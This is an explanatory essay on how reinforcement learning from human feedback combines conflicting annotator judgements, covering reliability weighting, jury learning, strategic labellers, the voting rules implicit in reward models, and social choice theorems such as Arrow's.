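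For many items, disagreement among annotators doesn't change the answer. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) found that majority labels captured annotators' opinions well when a post was clearly sexist. Munir and colleagues describe research that used simulated juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Changing the mix of people on the jury changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

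## Should some people's judgements count for more?

Majority rule gives everyone one vote, even when some people are much better judges than others. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, four others are right 60% of the time, and all five judge independently. A majority of the five is right about 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the best judge and ignore the rest. A weighted vote can do this automatically if there is a right answer and someone knows how reliable each judge is.

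### The best weights for independent judges

As with Condorcet's jurors, a vote from a judge who is right with probability p multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is correct by p/(1 − p). Multiplying the odds by a factor adds the factor's logarithm to the log odds, so the best weight for a vote is log(p/(1 − p)).

| How often the judge is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
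| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 |

A judge who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, but not six. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote for one answer is evidence for the other.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A learner that already had the right answers would not need to ask anyone, so it usually can't check how often each person is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for patient records, which can contain errors that nobody can check against the truth. Their method alternates between two steps:

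1. Guess the answer to each question, giving more weight to the people who seem more reliable. In the first round, everyone counts equally.
2. Estimate each person's reliability by comparing their answers with the guesses.

The program repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. It estimates separate error rates for each possible answer. For example, one doctor might rarely miss a disease but often diagnose it in healthy people, so that doctor's "healthy" should count for more than their "ill". The method for estimating demonstrators' skill from their behaviour works in a similar way.

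Giving some people's judgements more weight works well when there is a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, majority labels were correct 87.3% of the time, and Dawid and Skene's method was correct 94.4% of the time. About half of this advantage disappeared when mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones.

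### How a minority comes to look incompetent

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls Dawid and Skene's method "a popularity contest for labels", because it judges people by how much they agree with each other. This is a problem when people disagree about values.

Suppose nine raters judge whether 100 reviews of people's drafts are acceptable. They all agree on 70. The other 30 are blunt, and the same five raters accept all of them while the other four reject them all. If the program takes the majority's answers as correct, the five look perfect and the four look 70% accurate. A perfect score would give an infinite weight, so suppose the program caps accuracy at 99%. Each of the five then gets a weight of 4.60, and each of the four gets 0.85. The next time they split this way, the five win by about 23 to 3.4 instead of 5 to 4, and any one of the five would outvote all four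 combined.

Starting with vote shares instead of a firm majority only delays this. At first, the program assigns a 56% probability to the five being right about the blunt reviews. This rises to 95% after one round of estimating everyone's reliability, and after a second round the odds are about 27 million to one, even though the program has received no new information about the reviews.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found a similar problem in two real datasets, in which large groups of people rated chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. Dawid and Skene's method assigned a probability above 99% to one answer for 92% of the conversations in one dataset and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli argues that the method treated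 legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

Kohli measured success by how closely the results matched the full group's split. Someone who thinks every conversation is either safe or unsafe could reply that the method should produce a confident answer. The comparison can't show which view is right, so a designer has to decide whether each conversation has a right answer before choosing a method.

*NUTMEG* (2025) changes this kind of model by letting groups of annotators have different right answers, while still estimating how competent each annotator is. If the five and the four belonged to different groups, the model could learn both answers about blunt reviews. This would be harder if each group contained people from both sides.

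A learner can also measure reliability without rewarding agreement with the majority, by asking people the same question twice or including test questions whose answers nobody disputes. All nine raters could pass both checks and keep equal weights.

Even these tests can change the result a lot. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from data used to train chatbots, which reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so removing these annotators did more than reduce random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers don't express real preferences. But some people may be inconsistent because they are torn, and a filter would remove them too.

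### Expertise, stake and population share

There are other reasons to weight people differently, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that doing so violates anonymity, the principle that the result shouldn't change if two voters swap ballots. They leave open whether this principle should apply when people give feedback on AI.

Expertise is a good reason to give someone's judgement more weight when the question is factual. A doctor may know better than a patient how likely a treatment is to work. Expertise is a weaker reason when the question is about values, because doctors don't learn from medical training how much pain a patient should accept for another year of life.

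People's judgements may also deserve more weight because a decision affects them. Being affected sometimes gives people another kind of expertise, since members of a group may recognise an insult that others miss. But they also have to live with the consequences, which would matter even if they knew no more than anyone else. Some of those affected can't give feedback. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals, such as the pet whose owner asked about physical discipline.

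A program that gives more weight to the judgements of a comment's targets first has to work out who the targets are. *When the Majority is Wrong* trained a model to do this. Of the target groups it missed, 33% were racial and 23% were religious. This may only reflect how often those groups are targeted, but when the model misses a group, its members' judgements don't get the extra weight.

Another approach is to set a limit on how badly anyone can do. Suppose a blunt review is worth +1 to each of the five people who like blunt reviews and −1 to each of the four who don't, and a gentle review is worth −1 to each of the five and +1 to each of the four. Making every review blunt gives the highest total but leaves the four at −1. If nobody may average less than −0.2, at most 60% of reviews can be blunt. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez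 and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a limit is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here, each of the four would count 1.25 times as much as each of the five. Every mix of blunt and gentle reviews then has the same weighted total, so the limit determines the mix.

Weights can also correct an unrepresentative sample. If a group makes up half the population but only 20 of 100 annotators, each of its annotators should count 2.5 times and everyone else 0.625 times. This makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on 20 people. If answers vary equally in both groups, the 100 weighted annotators provide about as much information as 64 unweighted ones from a representative sample. Weighting can't recover the views of a group with no annotators.

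### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a system that makes the weights explicit. They used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. The annotators had also given their race, gender, politics and other details.

The system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts whether someone will like a film. It uses the comment's text, the annotator's groups and the annotator's own past ratings. The designer then describes a jury, for example six men and six women, with three people from each of four racial groups. The system randomly picks annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this 100 times with different jurors and reports the median jury's verdict.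 The designer can also vary the jury by subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

Predicting each person's ratings made the system more accurate. On average, its predictions were 0.61 points away from a person's actual rating. A standard model that gave one rating per comment was off by 0.90 points, and a version of the new system that used people's groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81. So most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. The standard model's error was also much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the new system's errors were similar for both groups (0.65 and 0.62).

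Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times as large as among the original annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's on about 14% of comments, which is the figure Munir and colleagues cite. Annotators tended to disagree more than usual about these comments.

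The moderators' choices may not explain all of that 14%, because the two sets of verdicts came from different models. The new system was better at predicting ratings even when the jurors were the comment's actual annotators. A fairer test would have run the new system twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with the dataset's original mix.

The jury's size and scoring rule matter as well as its membership. In this study, a comment counted as toxic if its average rating was at least 1. Three of twelve jurors could get a comment classed as toxic by rating it 4, even if everyone else rated it 0. A majority vote would have classed the same comment as not toxic, by nine to three.

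Xu and Jurgens extend the idea with DEM-MoE, a 2026 model designed to capture how people's views depend on combinations of traits, such as being both Black and a woman. Conitzer and colleagues propose a similar approach for chatbots. A model would predict how a representative sample of people would rate each reply, and a rule chosen in advance would combine the ratings.

### Who sets the weights?

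Whoever designs a jury has a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could leave out a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist system. A company might also blame the jury for decisions that are really its own. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up and letting people try out alternatives.

Ordinary RLHF involves the same choices, but they are harder to see because pooling everyone's labels sets the weights implicitly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in an idealised case where labellers never make mistakes, the system has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each question and doing what that person prefers. Someone who supplies ten times as many labels on every kind of question therefore has ten times the weight, even if nobody intended this.

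### The incentive to exaggerate

People who know how a system combines their ratings may be able to get more influence by lying. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which one person thinks a reply deserves a 3 out of 10 and two others give it a 6. The average is 5. If the first person reports a 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't help.

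*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can do the same in RLHF. One of its examples, restated in terms of reviews, has a labeller who values only candour and another who values only kindness. Review A has 0.5 units of each, and review B has 0.75 units of candour and no kindness. A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the system should choose A. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike kindness as much as they like candour, A appears to be worth only 0.5, and the system chooses B.

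In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, but such methods can also give poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the strict limits on strategyproof voting rules to prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can produce as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit.

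They get better results by making extra assumptions. Their method estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, such as candour or kindness, and chooses cautiously where the data are inconclusive. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person provides more comparisons. But the proof assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, so it doesn't cover cases where more candour necessarily means less kindness.

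The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If five people value bluntness at +1 and four value it at −4, the median is +1 but the average is −1.2. Under the median, the four can't change the result by exaggerating their distress, but they also get no extra protection if the distress is real.

Choosing a person at random and following their preference is strategyproof too, because lying can only hurt someone who is chosen. With nine equally weighted people, this produces blunt reviews five times out of nine, the same split as taking turns. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that it can do arbitrarily badly in theory, because it ignores how strongly people feel. On four sets of real preferences, including choices about kidney allocation and chatbot replies, it lost only a limited share of the possible benefit.

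These results mostly show what people could gain by lying, not how often they lie. Paid contractors may not know or care how a company uses their answers. Users and campaigners who want to change a chatbot's behaviour have more reason to exaggerate.

The random method allows unequal weights, but it stays strategyproof only if the designer sets them without looking at people's answers. Dawid and Skene's method sets them from those answers. A rater who understood this could side with the majority on questions they didn't care about, so as to be rated reliable, and then use the extra weight on the questions they did care about.

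## What does standard preference training do with conflicting judgements?

Most companies that train chatbots on people's comparisons pool everyone's answers and fit a reward model to them. They never choose a voting rule, but the fitting procedure acts as one when people disagree. In an idealised case, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

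### Why scores follow average win rates

Suppose that people compare every pair of responses equally often, that there is unlimited data, and that the model can give each response any score at all. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. The scores imply a prediction for every pair, such as that 62% of people will prefer A to B. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.
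2. Raising A's score makes the model predict more wins for A. This improves the fit if A really wins more often than the model predicts, and worsens it if A wins less often. At the best fit no small change helps, so A's predicted average win rate must equal its real one.
3. If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A will do better than B against every other response, and that A will beat B more than half the time. A's predicted average win rate is therefore higher than B's.
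4. Since the predicted and real averages are equal, A's real average win rate is higher too.

The proof does not require people to agree, or the Bradley–Terry formula to describe them correctly. The equality in the second step comes from a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Anderson and colleagues connected it to Borda's voting rule in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) then applied the result to RLHF.

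For the nine people with a draft, the win rates are:

| | Against blunt | Against gentle | Against praise only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 5/9 | 5/9 | 0.56 |
| Gentle | 4/9 | – | 9/9 | 0.72 |
| Praise only | 4/9 | 0/9 | – | 0.22 |

Gentle criticism gets the highest score. If blunt criticism has a score of 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.50 for gentle criticism and −1.02 for praise only. The model then predicts that 62% of people prefer gentle criticism to blunt, but only 44% do. It gets this pair wrong because the three scores that match the averages can't also match all three pairs. Collecting more answers from the same nine people would not fix this error.

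### A cleaning step that changes the winner

Now suppose that the engineers first replace the nine answers about each pair with a majority label. Blunt beats gentle, blunt beats praise only, and gentle beats praise only. A reward model trained on these labels ranks responses by how many of these contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Blunt criticism wins two contests, gentle criticism wins one and praise wins none, so blunt criticism now comes first. (The three labels never conflict, so the engineers also need some limit on the scores, or the gaps between them would grow forever.)

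The nine people gave the same judgements in both cases. Gentle criticism had been ahead because all nine preferred it to praise only, but majority labels discard the margin. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems take majority labels before training. An engineer could easily think of this as tidying the data and not realise that it can change which response wins.

Other companies collect only one label for most comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities under this assumption, but the "majority" for each pair is then the one person the company asked. If the company picks one of the nine people at random to judge each pair, gentle criticism wins both its contests 44% of the time and blunt criticism wins both of its contests 31% of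 the time. In the other 25% of cases, each of the three replies wins once.

But a real reward model is trained on thousands of comparisons about different drafts. If it treats similar comparisons alike, the single labels should add up to something close to the original 5–4 and 9–0 splits, and the model roughly recovers the Borda scores. So keeping only the majority of several labels can move a system further from the Borda result than collecting one label per comparison.

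### Broadly acceptable or bland?

Borda scores favour responses that most people find fairly good. Only four people rank gentle criticism first, but nobody ranks it last. Five people rank blunt criticism first, and four rank it last. Someone who wants a chatbot to avoid upsetting people may think gentle criticism is the right winner.

Critics of Borda's rule reply that it rewards blandness, because a distinctive answer that some people love and others hate can lose to one that nobody minds. The five people who want blunt criticism might also object that they are a majority, and that gentle criticism wins only because the data include a third option, praise only, which was nobody's first choice. Without that option, blunt criticism would win 5–4.

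A Borda score counts how many alternatives a person ranks below a response, so, like a majority vote, it doesn't measure how much better the person thinks the response is. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. This slightly helps most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant, so users are worse off on average.

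A better fitting procedure couldn't remove this flaw. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a mild preference and a desperate one can produce the same label. They also prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if people's judgements scatter around the average in the same way for every response, as they might if people were making random errors. They warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since some of the people with the strongest feelings may want something terrible.

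### Hidden context

In the college example, the reward model receives the question and the reply but not the student's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the model's input. It includes who the annotator is, which instructions they were following, and facts available to them but not to the model.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each response. The chance that someone prefers A to B is then:

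P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If A's average is 1 point higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, about 92% of people should prefer A. If both spreads are 2, only about 64% should. A close result on a single pair could come from similar averages or from wide spreads, and telling these apart takes many comparisons. For example, a response that sometimes beats excellent alternatives and sometimes loses to poor ones probably has a wide spread.

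Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest reply for half the comparisons and the more harmless reply for the other half. The researchers mixed the two halves without indicating to the model which half each comparison came from, then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the replies themselves. The figure was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the method could detect that information was missing, even without being given any indication of what it was.

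They also gave the reward models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The table includes a second version of their method, which predicts the probability of each of several possible scores.

| Reward model | How often it preferred the harmful reply | How often it identified the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
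|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises any reply that scores very badly on some of the data. When replies were judged by their average scores instead, the model that predicted ranges preferred the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did.

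That is a new way of settling disagreements, and it comes close to giving objectors a veto. A veto makes sense when people object that a reply would help someone build a weapon, but less sense when a few people dislike a harmless joke. A range of scores doesn't distinguish these cases. The method also treats a person's scores for two responses as unrelated, so it can't represent the fact that the same four people dislike every blunt review.

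### When one answer appears many times

A Borda score depends on which alternatives people compare. In most datasets, a language model wrote those alternatives, and language models tend to give the same answer in many slightly different wordings.

Suppose the nine people compare a large pool of reviews, and are evenly split between any two reviews of the same kind. If a fraction p of the pool contains only praise, gentle reviews beat blunt ones in average win rate by:

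(9p − 1) / 18

When praise makes up a third of the pool, gentle reviews lead by 0.11. When it makes up less than a ninth, blunt reviews have the higher average. An engineer could therefore change the winner by generating extra copies of the blunt and gentle reviews, without anyone changing their opinion.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They also demonstrate it with answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance got the highest average score at first, but descriptions about art overtook them after the researchers added near-copies of some answers.

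Procaccia and colleagues' repair gives more weight to unusual responses. They represent responses as points in a space, where similar texts are close together, and weight each response by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. If an engineer adds a near-copy of a response, the two mostly split the original's weight. They prove that this keeps the scores stable, and in the Paris example the scores hardly changed.

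The example was artificial, and Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often duplicates cause trouble in practice. The repair also depends on how the engineers measure similarity. Two reviews that differ by a single insult may be close together in the space but very different to a reader. The weights solve the problem of accidental copies, but someone must still decide what share of the space each kind of answer deserves.

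### A lower score for the reply that everyone prefers

If all annotators prefer A to B, A has a higher Borda score. Anyone who ranks B above some third response also ranks A above it, so A wins at least as often as B against every other response, and A beats B every time.

This guarantee can fail in a real reward model, which can't set each response's score independently because it calculates scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that the Bradley–Terry method and a broad family of similar methods can give a lower score to a response that everybody prefers.

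Here is a small example along the same lines. Two thirds of people value a review at its bluntness plus twice its clarity. The other third value it at half its clarity minus its bluntness. Everyone likes clarity, but people disagree about bluntness. They compare four reviews, with bluntness and clarity measured from a typical level of 0:

| Review | Bluntness | Clarity | Value to two thirds of people | Value to one third | Learned score |
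|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.015 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers D to C, because D is slightly clearer and the people who like bluntness care more about clarity. But the best-fitting model has a weight of about 0.33 on bluntness and 0.21 on clarity, so it scores D slightly below C. The large, contested differences between A, B and the other two reviews mostly determine the weights. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely affects the fit, and changing the weights enough to correct the mistake would make the model fit the other pairs worse.

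Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. When people disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two responses' scores fits the dissenters' answers badly, which limits how large the gaps can be. Training then uses the available gaps for the comparisons that affect the fit most. They prove that the problem can persist in more flexible models, including small neural networks. For weighted sums, under some further assumptions, it disappears if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two responses in each pair always differ by the same amount. Engineers could get closer to this condition by choosing comparisons more carefully, but real datasets are unlikely to meet it exactly.

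Large groups of people rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One reply could then be better than another by every principle and still earn a lower score.

Majority labels don't fix the problem, because Ge and colleagues prove that, for weighted sums, any rule that uses only the majority's side in each pair must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Their alternative considers only rankings that the model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that could come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills the remaining places in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm with a similar aim. On both simulated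 and real data, the algorithm violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry method.

Dong and colleagues find that another natural response, giving the model more features, can expose a different problem. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A model with too few features may be unable to tell A from C and so miss some of these preferences. A model that can tell all three apart has to fit the whole cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

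In the experiments, which included people's ratings of jokes and sushi, models often fitted best with an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data, extra features can't make the best possible fit worse, because a model can ignore them. That result may therefore come partly from fitting too many features to too little data, but the cycle remains a problem however much data there is.

### How training magnifies a small lead

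An error of 0.001 in a score might seem harmless, and so might a lead of 0.50 for gentle criticism. But the chatbot then trains to raise its scores, held back only by the penalty for drifting from its starting point. In the ideal case, it ends up giving each response with a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(k × score)

The number k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each kind of review, the scores from the nine people lead to these results:

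| k | Gentle | Blunt | Praise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 5 | 93% | 7% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

At the strongest setting, the chatbot almost never gives the kind of review that five of the nine people wanted most. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme version of this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, a chatbot that only maximises the score always gives the first.

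Xiao and colleagues show that the usual penalty biases the chatbot even if the reward model is perfect, because it pulls the chatbot towards the replies it gave before preference training. Suppose people are evenly split between two replies, so both get the same score. A chatbot that started out giving the first reply 90% of the time would continue to do so. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the chatbot gives each reply as often as the reward model's scores imply people would choose it. In tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch between the chatbot and the reward model by 29% and 41%.

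But a chatbot can match the reward model without matching people. For the nine people, Xiao and colleagues' method would produce the row where k is 1. Praise-only reviews would appear 12% of the time, though nobody ranks them first, and blunt reviews would appear only 33% of the time, though more than half of the people rank them first. The method removes the distortion from the second stage of training but keeps the one from the first. Matching is also a poor aim for factual questions, where a chatbot shouldn't give a wrong answer 10% of the time just because 10% of people believe it.

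Recent measurements confirm that trained models give less varied answers, but preference training isn't always the main cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

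| Version | Imitating example answers | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its variety by imitating two other language models, before it saw any preferences. One of its largest losses was a 78% drop on prompts about contested values. The Instruct version learned from more varied examples and lost more at the preference stage. The effects of the two stages are hard to separate completely, because the Instruct version started as a copy of the Think version after imitation and had to recover some of the variety already lost.

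Losing some of this variety was an improvement, because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, the drop in variety on one set of programming problems was 38% as large, so most of the original drop came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following instructions, the drop was still 83% as large. The study can't show what happens to disagreements between people, because another language model judged some of the preference pairs. But it does show that changing only the reward model may not restore a range of views that the chatbot lost earlier.

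### Choosing the rule on purpose

If the training method already acts as a voting rule, engineers could choose a rule and design the method to follow it. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) do this in *Differential Voting* by changing the reward model's loss.

One of their losses imitates the Copeland rule. It levels off once a response is clearly ahead, so turning a narrow lead into a huge one barely reduces it. Another imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. The nine people make 27 judgements. Ranking blunt first, gentle second and praise last contradicts eight of them, while swapping the first two contradicts nine, so the Kemeny rule chooses blunt criticism.

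An and colleagues prove only that their Copeland-style loss favours the majority's side when the model fits one pair by itself, but a reward model has to fit all the pairs with one set of scores. Their loss also penalises large gaps between scores, which would otherwise grow forever. With a very light penalty, the nine people's judgements lead to blunt criticism, as the Copeland rule requires. With a heavy one, all the gaps are small, the loss no longer levels off, and the model adds up the sizes of the majorities much as Borda's rule does, so gentle criticism wins again. An engineer who chose this loss to follow majorities could therefore undo that choice by increasing the penalty, which looks like a purely technical setting.

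Wojtowicz and colleagues would start from the consequences instead. They summarise a model by how much its choices would help or harm each person, work out which combinations of effects are possible, let designers pick one, and then translate that choice back into a model. A designer could see that one option leaves four people out of nine badly off, which is hard to see in the loss formula. But this requires an estimate of each person's preferences, which can't be recovered from a pool of anonymous comparisons.

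## Is there a fair way to combine conflicting preferences into one?

If engineers can choose which voting rule a reward model follows, they will want a fair one. Mathematicians and economists have looked for one since the eighteenth century, and have proved that no rule based only on people's rankings has every property people might reasonably ask for. A rule that also considers how much people care could do better, but this information is much harder to get.

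### A group that goes round in circles

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol rank the three ways to review a draft:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Blunt | Gentle | Praise only |
| Bob | Gentle | Praise only | Blunt |
| Carol | Praise only | Blunt | Gentle |

Ann and Carol prefer blunt to gentle criticism. Ann and Bob prefer gentle criticism to praise only. Bob and Carol prefer praise only to blunt criticism. So every option loses to another by 2–1, a pattern called a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the group's are not, and there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats each of the others.

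Dong and colleagues use a cycle like this to show how a reward model fails. To predict that two thirds of people will choose blunt over gentle criticism, the model has to score blunt criticism 0.69 higher. It also has to score gentle criticism 0.69 above praise only, which puts blunt criticism 1.39 above praise only. But two thirds of the group prefer praise only to blunt criticism. The model fits these preferences best by giving all three the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair.

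Dong and colleagues cite a proof that, under a general model of people's preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Cycles are rarer with few options. If everyone ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be about 6% with three people and would level off at about 9% in large groups.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered every rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, and set five conditions:

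- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- The group's ranking is consistent. If it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where they put other options. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences the group always adopts.

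Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options.

The full proof is long, but a weaker version is short. Suppose the rule treats all people alike and all options alike, which is stricter than having no dictator. Independence then means that the group's order of any two options depends only on how many people prefer each. With three people, there are three ways the rule could settle a 2–1 vote:

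1. The two people win. Then the rankings of Ann, Bob and Carol produce a cycle.
2. The one person wins. Then they produce the same cycle in reverse.
3. The options tie. Now suppose Ann ranks blunt, gentle, praise, Bob ranks gentle, blunt, praise, and Carol ranks blunt, praise, gentle. Blunt ties with gentle, and gentle ties with praise, so blunt should tie with praise. But all three people prefer blunt criticism to praise only, so the group has to rank it higher.

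Borda's rule, which standard reward models follow in the idealised case, avoids cycles by giving up independence. Each option gets two points for every first place and one for every second place. For the nine people with a draft, gentle criticism gets 13 points, blunt criticism 10 and praise only 4. If the five people who rank blunt criticism first decide that they prefer praise only to gentle criticism, gentle criticism drops to 8 points and blunt criticism wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether blunt or gentle criticism is better.

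### When lying pays

People who know this could pretend to have changed their minds. Suppose three of the five really prefer praise only to gentle criticism. Blunt and gentle criticism then tie on 10 points. Either of the other two could break the tie in favour of blunt criticism by ranking gentle criticism last, even though they prefer it to praise only.

If at least three options can win, any rule that always picks a single winner from people's rankings either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards a person for lying about their ranking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s.

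The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover rules that use chance, such as following a randomly chosen person. It also assumes that people could have any ranking, so it does not apply to the median rating, where each person just wants the result to be as close as possible to their own rating. Conitzer and colleagues add that people have less incentive to lie if they don't know how others will vote or which rule will apply, but warn that designers often can't count on this.

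### Do these theorems make alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique democratic rule for training an AI system on people's feedback. Two companies could hire annotators with the same preferences and still end up with different models, so Mishra wants companies to publish their voting rules.

An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the rule can matter:

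| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda's rule chooses C. Instant runoff removes C because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A method called ranked pairs starts from the majority cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) and ignores the narrowest win, A's over B, so B wins.

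Mishra also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen to argue that no system trained this way can respect everyone's private preferences. Sen's example involves a prudish man, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man decides what he reads, the prude refuses the book and the lewd man reads it, even though both would prefer the prude to read it.

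Mishra's example doesn't show this conflict. Two annotators rank what a chatbot could say about whether a political party is fascist. One ranks staying neutral first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. The other ranks "not fascist" first, staying neutral second and "fascist" last. Mishra finds an inconsistency here, but "not fascist" satisfies all of Sen's conditions, because it respects both annotators' protected choices and there is no alternative that they both prefer.

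Sen's theorem is a problem for chatbots mainly when people care about what the chatbot tells others. A company could ignore those preferences and let each user decide about their own conversations. But it would then sometimes have to reject an outcome that everyone prefers, as in the book example.

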